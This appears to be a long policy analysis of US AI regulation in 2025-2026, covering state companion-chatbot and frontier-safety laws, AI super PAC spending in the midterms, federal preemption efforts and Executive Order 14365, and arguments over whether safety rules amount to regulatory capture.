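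By September, Tobey and colleagues' list of companion chatbot laws included five of the six states, all except Arizona. The March drafts may not have passed with their exemptions, however. Nebraska's bill looked certain to die in committee when Transformer wrote about it, and Colorado legislators were already discussing whether to remove their bill's exemptions.

The industry had changed its tactics since the year before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI chatbot safety bills under threat as Newsom ponders restrictions* (2025), technology companies lobbied against both chatbot bills that California's legislature passed that September. Newsom signed the milder one and vetoed the stricter one, which would have let children and their parents sue. Supporting a mild bill can be a better strategy than opposing every bill, especially on a subject as popular as child safety. Sam Hiner of the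 Young People's Alliance, which wanted a different bill in Hawaii, worried that legislators would pass a weak law and think they had solved the problem. If Baumgartner and colleagues' results apply to the states, he was right to worry, because the weak law would be hard to change once it became existing policy.

The exemption for chatbots inside larger services also favours big companies over startups more clearly than anything in SB 53 does. It was linked to Google and concerned child safety.

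### Colorado's AI Act and the states that declined to copy it

Startups have had more success against another kind of law. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state AI law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by software that helps make important decisions about people. It covered developers of such software and companies that use it in areas such as jobs, housing, health and finance. They would have to manage risks, assess the effects of their systems every year and notify the people concerned. Like the chatbot laws, it had no exemption based on computing power, so it could cover a small company that sorts job applications.

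Governor Jared Polis signed the law but suggested that a task force recommend changes to it. Startups and other businesses objected to its cost and breadth. The legislature failed to agree on changes in its regular 2025 session, but in an August special session it delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025). In April 2026 the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI to block the law, as LexisNexis' *ChatGPT draws state lawmakers attention to AI* reported. The legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that year.

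The delay helped the law's opponents. Before a law takes effect, few of its defenders have something to lose, and companies had not yet spent much on complying with this one. The opponents therefore kept much of the advantage that normally belongs to the side defending existing policy, even though they had lost the vote in 2024. Startups, larger companies, the governor and the federal government all wanted changes, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the eventual retreat.

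Other states considered similar bills in 2025. Virginia's legislature passed one in February, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, saying that it put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" without large legal departments. Connecticut's chief innovation officer warned legislators that compliance would take substantial time and money and might drive new companies elsewhere. The Connecticut bill passed the Senate but went no further. Texas's original bill was stricter than Colorado's in one respect, because it let individuals sue, but the final law places only narrow duties on developers.

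The argument about startups persuaded officials of both parties, including Polis, a Democrat, and Youngkin, a Republican. It is also convenient for larger companies, which can let startups make the case for them, much as the telephone companies relied on consumer groups in the tax campaign. The startups may still be sincere. Baumgartner and colleagues note that the consumer groups really did want the tax abolished.

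These bills could have done the kind of harm Sacks described, but they were a response to discrimination, not to warnings of catastrophe, and their opponents mostly won.

### Comparing the two sides' money

Organisations that lobby in Washington must report how much they spend and on which issues. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, the average business corporation spent about $1.05 million on lobbying and the average citizens' group about $178,000. If AI lobbying follows that pattern, AI companies and their investors should easily outspend safety campaigners.

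Lobbying totals are a poor way to test this for AI. A large technology company's total also includes its lobbying on taxes, trade and electricity. Some of the money is also hard to assign to a side. Anthropic lobbied to weaken one AI safety bill, SB 1047, in July 2024 and in support of another, SB 53, a year later. State totals also omit some of the most useful work. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a group can hand a legislator a model bill without registering as a lobbyist or listing it as an expense.

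Election spending is easier to compare than lobbying. It departs from the usual pattern in that both sides have received money from the AI industry, and the side that wants stricter rules spent more in 2026.

### The two networks

Most of this money went through super PACs, political committees that are allowed to spend unlimited sums on elections but not to coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, started in August 2025 and supports light federal regulation. Its main backers are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, which supports stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future.

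Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC network. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money was not used on elections. The condition matters legally, but its practical effect is limited because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, other donors can give more of their money to campaigns.

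The post-election figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
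| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

These sums are large for single-issue groups, but other donors spent far more. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Those amounts are much more than Leading the Future spent, so the donors evidently had other political interests too.

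Leading the Future announced early on that it had $140 million committed, but by the election it had spent well under half of that. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge found that the group had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a campaign finance watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

### The race against Alex Bores

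Both networks spent mainly on primaries, where each party's voters choose their candidate. Advertising may have more effect in these elections because few people vote and many of the candidates are unknown. Together, the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than 40% of it on the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district.

One candidate, Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Leading the Future wanted to defeat him and Public First wanted to elect him. He lost to Micah Lasher.

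Bores lost even though the network that supported him spent $15 million, almost twice the $8 million that the opposing network spent. Attacks may work better than praise, or voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI, and a single race cannot show which. Leading the Future's supporters could still reasonably call the result their most important win, and it looks like a warning to any state legislator considering an AI bill.

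The campaign also hurt the winning side. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he withdrew the second donation after the primary because OpenAI's employees protested so strongly. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

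Two other sponsors of state AI laws won seats in Congress. They were Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the main sponsors of Colorado's AI Act. Public First helped both. It gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and it spent $600,000 against the Republican whom Rutinel unseated. Of the three best-known sponsors of broad state AI laws who ran for Congress with Public First's support, two won, so sponsoring such a law does not seem to end a political career.

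### The general election in November

The networks were more cautious in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Campaign finance researchers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

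In one late exception, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the two industries' spending together. By the morning after the election, twelve of the competitive races they had spent money on had been decided, and their side had lost nine. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But most of the money on the losing side had nothing to do with AI. The cryptocurrency industry had spent more than $64 million opposing Sherrod Brown, who won his Senate race in Ohio.

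White's figures also include money from people who want AI regulated. She counts Rutinel's victory as a win for "AI money" but notes that the other AI super PACs would disagree. A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules. It spent $612,000 in North Carolina against a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and the Republican lost.

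### Why a win rate proves little

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of their races, and Public First's won about 59%. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Leading the Future spent its money better.

A group could have almost exactly the same election record as Leading the Future without spending any money. As an invented example, if it backs 40 candidates in safe seats who each have a 95% chance of winning, and eight others who each have an even chance, then on average 38 of the 40 and four of the eight will win, or 42 of 48 in total.

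White calls this a strategy of backing winners. A group gives fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns some goodwill and raises its success rate. She found that Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, took the same approach in 2024. Of the 39 candidates it endorsed, 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning and 32 already held the seat.

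Losses are just as hard to interpret. Groups that want to change a result spend most on close races, where some candidates will lose regardless of the spending. In 2026 a strong national swing to the Democrats also hurt Republicans, with or without AI money behind them. Graham might have lost by more without that money. To measure the effect of the spending, a researcher would need to know how each race would have gone without it, and could start with forecasts made before the advertisements began.

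Valerie Foushee, a Democratic member of Congress from North Carolina, narrowly won her primary in March after a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help her. The money could plausibly have made the difference there, but few other races combined a close result with heavy spending on one side.

### After the votes

Donors may not get the policies they want even if their spending elects a candidate. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails" after the election and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

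Election money might influence politicians who never receive any, because they fear that a super PAC will spend against them next time. Kalla and Broockman similarly point out that politicians may respond to donations that a donor has not yet given. If so, Bores's defeat could affect other legislators more than his vote in Congress would have. But the threat works only while politicians believe it, and White thinks Brown's victory in Ohio has made the cryptocurrency industry's threats less frightening. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money.

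Neither network can explain the state laws of 2025. Leading the Future began in August of that year, when SB 53 was already in its second chamber and the RAISE Act had passed both. Nearly all the spending described here was on federal races, but it could still affect state laws through Congress, since the networks disagree about whether a single federal standard should replace them. To get strict federal rules, Leading the Future's opponents need a House majority, 60 Senate votes and the president's signature, so a few senators who side with Leading the Future may be enough to block those rules. Leading the Future's side needs the same votes and signature to pass a federal law that overrides the states.

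## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Lawyers call both preemption. Opponents of state AI laws have pressed for preemption since the spring of 2025, and one of their main arguments has been that state laws harm startups. A company that sells online usually has customers in every state, so it has to find out what each state requires, and a small company has less revenue to pay for that work. On this reasoning, fifty mild laws could do more damage than one strict law, and only Congress can solve the problem.

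At a Washington debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He said that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The frontier safety laws are a weaker example of inconsistency, since New York and Illinois largely followed California.

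CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the assumptions about adoption came from CCIA. The estimate covers the federal budget, so it doesn't measure what startups would gain.

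### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt in May 2025. They added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. The House passed the bill 215 to 214.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Senate's rules exclude provisions that have little to do with federal money. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban on state AI laws into a condition on broadband funding. A later version applied only to states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund.

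Large technology companies, their trade groups and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium, citing the "1,000+" state bills and competition with China. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, warned that "fifty different AI regulatory regimes" would weaken America in that competition, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025).

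The clause drew broader opposition. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, sent another. Child safety groups, musicians' organisations and AI safety groups such as Encode also campaigned against it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had the most influence on the outcome. Her state's music industry had backed a 2024 law that protects performers from AI copies of their voices, and the moratorium threatened that law. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, provided they did not burden AI disproportionately. Critics thought this condition would make the exemptions worthless. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed removing the moratorium entirely.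 The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the clause. Once the deal had collapsed, its supporters knew they would lose and had little reason to go on record against child safety and their own states' powers. A few Republicans had decided the outcome, and the compromise is good evidence of what worried them. Cruz made concessions on children and performers but offered no exemption for frontier safety laws. He probably would have offered one if AI safety advocates had controlled the decisive votes.

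AI safety advocates helped organise the opposition, and some unlikely politicians shared part of their concern. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said in June that she had voted for the budget bill without knowing about the clause. She objected mainly on grounds of states' rights, but she also thought it dangerous to restrict states when nobody knew what AI could do in ten years. Her vote mattered because the House had passed the bill by one vote and would have to vote again. The advocates probably helped the coalition, but it might well have won without them, because governors and attorneys general would have defended their own powers even without warnings about catastrophe.

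Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn but dropped the idea in early December. Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation* describes both exclusions as bipartisan decisions.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, two months after Sacks accused Anthropic of damaging startups. The Federal Register published the order as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order's first objection to state regulation is that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Trump also gave Sacks a role in choosing which state laws to challenge and in drafting a proposal for Congress.

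A president cannot cancel a state law, so Trump directed federal agencies to pressure the states. Attorney General Pam Bondi had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. She did so on 9 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). The task force could argue that a state was unconstitutionally regulating commerce beyond its borders, or that existing federal rules overrode the state's law.

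The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that makes AI models alter truthful outputs, or that forces companies to disclose information in violation of their right to free speech. Trump named only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act were candidates too, since both require disclosures.

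The order made states on the list ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme Congress had created to extend high-speed internet. These funds pay for things like training and telehealth. About $21 billion of the programme's money remained after states had planned their networks. Agencies also had to consider similar conditions on other grants, such as requiring a state to promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

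The Federal Communications Commission was also to consider a national disclosure standard after the Commerce Department published its list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs. The administration's theory, which no court had tested, was that a state deceives consumers if it makes a developer adjust a model's answers to reduce bias.

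Finally, Sacks and the president's science adviser were to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. They could not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, or state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the recommendation to Congress. The order did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, but the Los Angeles Times reported that the White House had said it would not target such laws.

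Trump's proposed exemptions do not fit very well with the argument that state AI laws burden startups. He proposed to leave alone laws on chatbots and children, which can impose heavy duties on a very small company, but put at risk frontier safety laws, which apply to almost no startups.

### Which threats the administration carried out

The Justice Department has joined lawsuits against state AI laws, but a private company, Elon Musk's xAI, started the two best-known ones. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. The department asked to join two weeks later and the court agreed, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity. Its complaint also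 said the law would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups", which does not make a law unconstitutional, as Prentzel (2026) reported in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*.

No court ruled on that claim before Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but Colorado had begun backing away from its original law well before the suit. In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case concerns a frontier safety law.

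The FTC voted on 1 July, nearly four months late, to seek comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's could be preempted. Colorado had already repealed the law by then, Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which reviews the year's federal moves up to 29 November, does not mention any published Commerce list.

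Officials had not acted on the broadband threat by autumn. They had promised rules for the non-deployment funds in March, then June, then the summer, but had not issued them by 30 September, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. The delay affected states with and without AI laws. New Hampshire, for example, was waiting to learn how it could use nearly $200 million.

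California and Illinois were the last two states to have their broadband plans approved. In June, the head of the responsible agency gave reasons for the delays other than punishment for the states' AI policies, such as mapping errors in California and high costs in Illinois (Roth, *Broadband Breakfast*, 2026). The agency approved both plans by the end of September.

The administration got its clearest result in Utah, with a memo against HB 286, a bill on frontier AI safety and child protection. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, unseated a state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce the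 bill.

Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez would not advance an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted, citing Trump's view that AI is a federal matter. Among other things, the bill would have given parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots. Trump's opposition to state AI laws therefore seems to have discouraged at least one bill on a subject he had exempted, although Perez may have had other reasons.

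### State lawmaking after the order

The best before-and-after comparison is Brennen's midyear count for New York University's Center on Technology Policy. By that count, states passed 109 AI laws, 10% fewer than the 121 passed in the first half of 2025, and the number of states that passed at least one fell 26%, from 39 to 29. States also did more on child safety and data centres, two of the exempted subjects.

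This is consistent with the order having worked, but there are other possible explanations. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so up to four of the ten missing states may have dropped out for that reason alone. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on 1 July. The order also covered every state at once, so there is no unaffected group of states for comparison.

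Differences in BEAD funding are weak evidence that the broadband threat deterred states from passing AI laws. If the threat had worked, states with more money at stake should have been less likely to pass them. States without a new AI law did have more funding on average, at $921 million against $742 million for states with one. But Brennen calculated that California alone would reverse the gap once it passed an AI law, raising the average to $874 million for states with a new law and lowering it to $780 million for those without. California passed its laws in September.

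The shift in subjects is also less clear than it looks. States passed 28 data centre laws in the first half of 2026 and 27 in the first half of 2025, so mostly their content changed, moving from tax breaks towards restrictions. The growth in chatbot laws followed deaths and lawsuits that were unrelated to Trump's order. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted legislators anyway, and suggests that the exemptions may have reduced the order's chilling effect. States also passed laws on subjects Trump had not exempted, including health insurance and prices set by AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

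California's 13 AI laws and the Illinois frontier law, all enacted since July, would bring the total to at least 123 if the NYU centre counts them the same way. That is well below the 159 it counted for all of 2025, but it leaves out every other law enacted since July. At least 30 states have now acted, compared with 46 in 2025. Legislators remained interested, introducing more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. The order may have stopped a few bills in states where Republicans wanted to stay on good terms with the White House, but there is little sign that it stopped many elsewhere.

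### The bills in Congress

The White House published its recommendation on 20 March 2026, and members of Congress wrote their own bills. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. States would have kept their rules on how people and companies use AI, along with general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

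The draft is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, it would override California's law on disclosing training data and parts of its law on marking AI-generated content, and would put frontier safety under federal rules. Most state laws on chatbots and automated decisions would have survived, so a startup with customers in many states would still have faced most of the patchwork of state laws that had prompted the push for preemption.

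An AI safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter of 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. The House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it in July, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses, to publish their plans for handling severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside reviews. The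 bill would bar states from adding new duties for developers on those subjects.

On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but leave stricter ones in place. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, California could not keep its 15-day deadline, but another state could demand reports within 24 hours. The original bill would have ruled out both. Someone would have to decide which laws count as stricter, which is easy for deadlines and harder for audits. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte has not agreed to the new version, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

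There is some agreement on how to divide federal and state responsibilities. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that on 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks while states govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee. Fiefia takes a similar view. Defenders of state power thus seem more willing to give up authority over catastrophic risk from frontier models than over other subjects, provided that Congress acts on it.

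Congress had passed no preemption law by the end of November. Pending bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. They will have 56 Senate seats, so a strict federal law of the kind Trahan wants would normally need votes from at least four Republican senators, as well as Trump's signature.

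## Whether safety rules favour the companies that ask for them

For more than fifty years, economists have argued that companies often want regulation because it protects them from competitors. Sacks drew on this idea when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. A November 2025 draft of Trump's executive order, which Transformer published in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*, repeated the charge, blaming "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for state laws such as those in California and Colorado. Colorado's law is a poor example of a law produced by fear of catastrophe, because it dealt with discrimination by software.

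### Why a company might want to be regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a line Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*. Many people at the time assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A government can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as fix prices or keep out new competitors. Stigler pointed out that the board licensing American airlines had not let any new major carrier start since 1938.

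The theory depends on unequal stakes. If a rule costs each consumer a few dollars and earns an industry millions, only the industry has much reason to lobby. Dickinson expects the same to happen with AI, and would rather have courts deal with harm from AI under general negligence and fraud law.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such rules can have sincere supporters. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for religious reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they profited when the legal shops closed for a day. The two groups did not have to cooperate, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Yandle thought the profit-seekers cared most about the details of a law, so that is where to look for their influence. Anthropic is an unusual case because it could be both a sincere supporter of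 safety rules and a company that profits from them.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a rule that also costs it money. The condition is roughly:

rise in market price > rise in the company's own cost per unit

Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to a large company's costs and $5 to its smaller rivals' costs, and the market price rises by $3. If sales stay the same, the large company earns $2 more on each unit and its rivals earn $2 less. In Anthropic's case, the rivals in this theory are companies that train competing models. Most AI startups build products on another company's model, so they are possible customers for Anthropic.

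### A $2 million rule, with and without an exemption

Rules often hurt small companies more because part of the cost is the same for every company. Suppose a safety law makes each company hire two specialists, a lawyer and an outside auditor, at a total cost of $2 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law exempts revenue below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
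| $10 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |
| $100 million | 2% | nothing |
| just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without an exemption, the burden as a share of revenue is 5,000 times greater for the smallest company than for the largest. Sacks's argument depends on this situation. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and the largest pays $2 million, so the law slightly favours the startup. The largest company keeps an advantage over a rival that has just crossed the exemption threshold, but the rival's cost is 0.4% of its revenue, which will seldom decide who wins a market.

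Some costs also grow with a company's size. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal law included fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million can discourage them from growing past that threshold. If a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, it needs $10 million in new revenue to recover the $2 million cost of complying. It would be better off just below $500 million than at $505 million, but better off still at $520 million. A fast-growing startup would probably pass through that range in weeks, so it has more reason to worry that legislators will lower the threshold later.

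### Costs that reach exempt startups

Startups dispute that the revenue exemptions spare them extra compliance work, as Lawfare notes in a discussion of Amodei's principles for regulation. The work could reach them through contracts, for example. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), advises businesses that depend on advanced AI tools to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers, because it expects these subjects to shape future contracts. A startup could have to accept new terms from its model supplier and answer the same questions from its customers. But large customers already ask about security, so only part of this work would be new.

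The effect of safety rules on open-weight models could be a bigger problem. Developers publish the parameters of these models, so anyone can download, run and adapt the models without paying for each use. If a law discouraged large developers from releasing open-weight models, startups would lose a cheap source of models even if the law placed no duties on them. Companies that sell access to closed models, including Anthropic, would gain.

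Some of Anthropic's proposals could favour it over developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, proposes that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, and that developers protect their models' parameters from theft. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot keep them secret. The essay does not explain how these rules would apply to open-weight models.

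A few startups could also meet the threshold themselves. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local lobbying, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful might, because developing a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the proposal that accompanied Amodei's June essay, would cover some of them before they had any revenue, because it applies to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

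### Evidence that could separate capture from concern

A company seeking regulatory capture should favour rules that cost its rivals more than itself, while a sincerely worried company should accept rules that are expensive for it if they reduce the danger. Many positions are consistent with either motive, so they are weak evidence of which one a company has.

Anthropic's support for chip export controls does not show whether the company is motivated by safety or profit. Amodei says the controls have caused problems with business partners the company depends on, but they also hold back its Chinese competitors. A company's dislike of open-weight models is also ambiguous, because it could object to them either because users can remove the safeguards or because they are free.

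In July 2025, Anthropic suggested covering companies with revenue of around $100 million or annual spending of around $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier ai models* (2025). A $2 million cost would be 2% of revenue for a company at the $100 million threshold, so a sceptic could see the proposal as an attempt to burden mid-sized rivals. But Anthropic then endorsed California's $500 million revenue threshold and used the same figure in its own 2026 framework. A company that wanted to trap smaller competitors should have kept the threshold low. The framework's computation threshold is a tenth of California's, but its revenue and spending tests still exclude nearly all startups.

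Liability is probably the best test, because its cost grows with the harm a company does, and the largest sellers have the most to lose. Anthropic proposed shared liability for catastrophes in 2024 and opposed the liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois in 2026. In November, Amodei wrote that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. He preferred a fault-based standard, which is easier on developers than one that makes them pay for any harm their models cause. Even so, this record is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wants regulation to shield itself.

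Amodei has also listed decisions that he says cost Anthropic money, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the list in his newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, while selected partners used them to repair security flaws. It blocks so many biology questions that competitors advertise their looser filters. It also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

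Amodei was answering a list by Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that a model was safe, and that it spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei defended the changed promise as necessary flexibility and admitted that Anthropic had made mistakes in some of Calvin's other examples. Amodei's own list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence about its lobbying, since a company can restrain itself and still want laws that hurt its rivals.

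### The "DMV for AI"

By June 2026 Amodei thought laws requiring disclosure were no longer enough. He wanted a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Under it, outside experts would have to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

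Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a different design that summer. He wanted the industry to fund a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers pay for and which polices them under government supervision. Developers would at first submit frontier models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the reviews could later become compulsory, as The Indian Express reported in *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years, proposes Frontier AI Standards*. Models from startups and universities would be exempt unless they were at the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*.

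Sacks attacked this idea in August and attributed it to both Hassabis and Amodei. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, quotes him at length. He argued that the label "self-regulatory" was misleading, because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing and that China would overtake the United States. He compared the likely delays with those at the drug and aviation regulators, which he said take years.

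Sacks was right that a compulsory review would amount to government approval, whatever it was called. His comparison with drugs is much weaker, because Amodei says drug approval usually takes seven or eight years, while Hassabis proposed a review of 30 days. The wait could grow if the reviewing body had too few staff or took on more kinds of model. But the models under review would be frontier models, so the companies asking for the review would face most of the delays.

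The greater risk of capture comes from how the body is funded and how it decides which models to cover. A body that depends on the large developers for money and technical staff may be reluctant to fail their models. It would also define frontier models by their scores on tests it chose, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. A small company with a cheap but very capable model could therefore be covered. Hassabis wanted independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, which would help only if they had enough votes to affect its decisions.

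*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that many other groups would try to influence a central AI regulator. AI may threaten the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, for example. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object that rules for a few frontier companies would not address the power of the large technology companies. They want a new expert agency that would require safety tests, promote competition and protect personal data.

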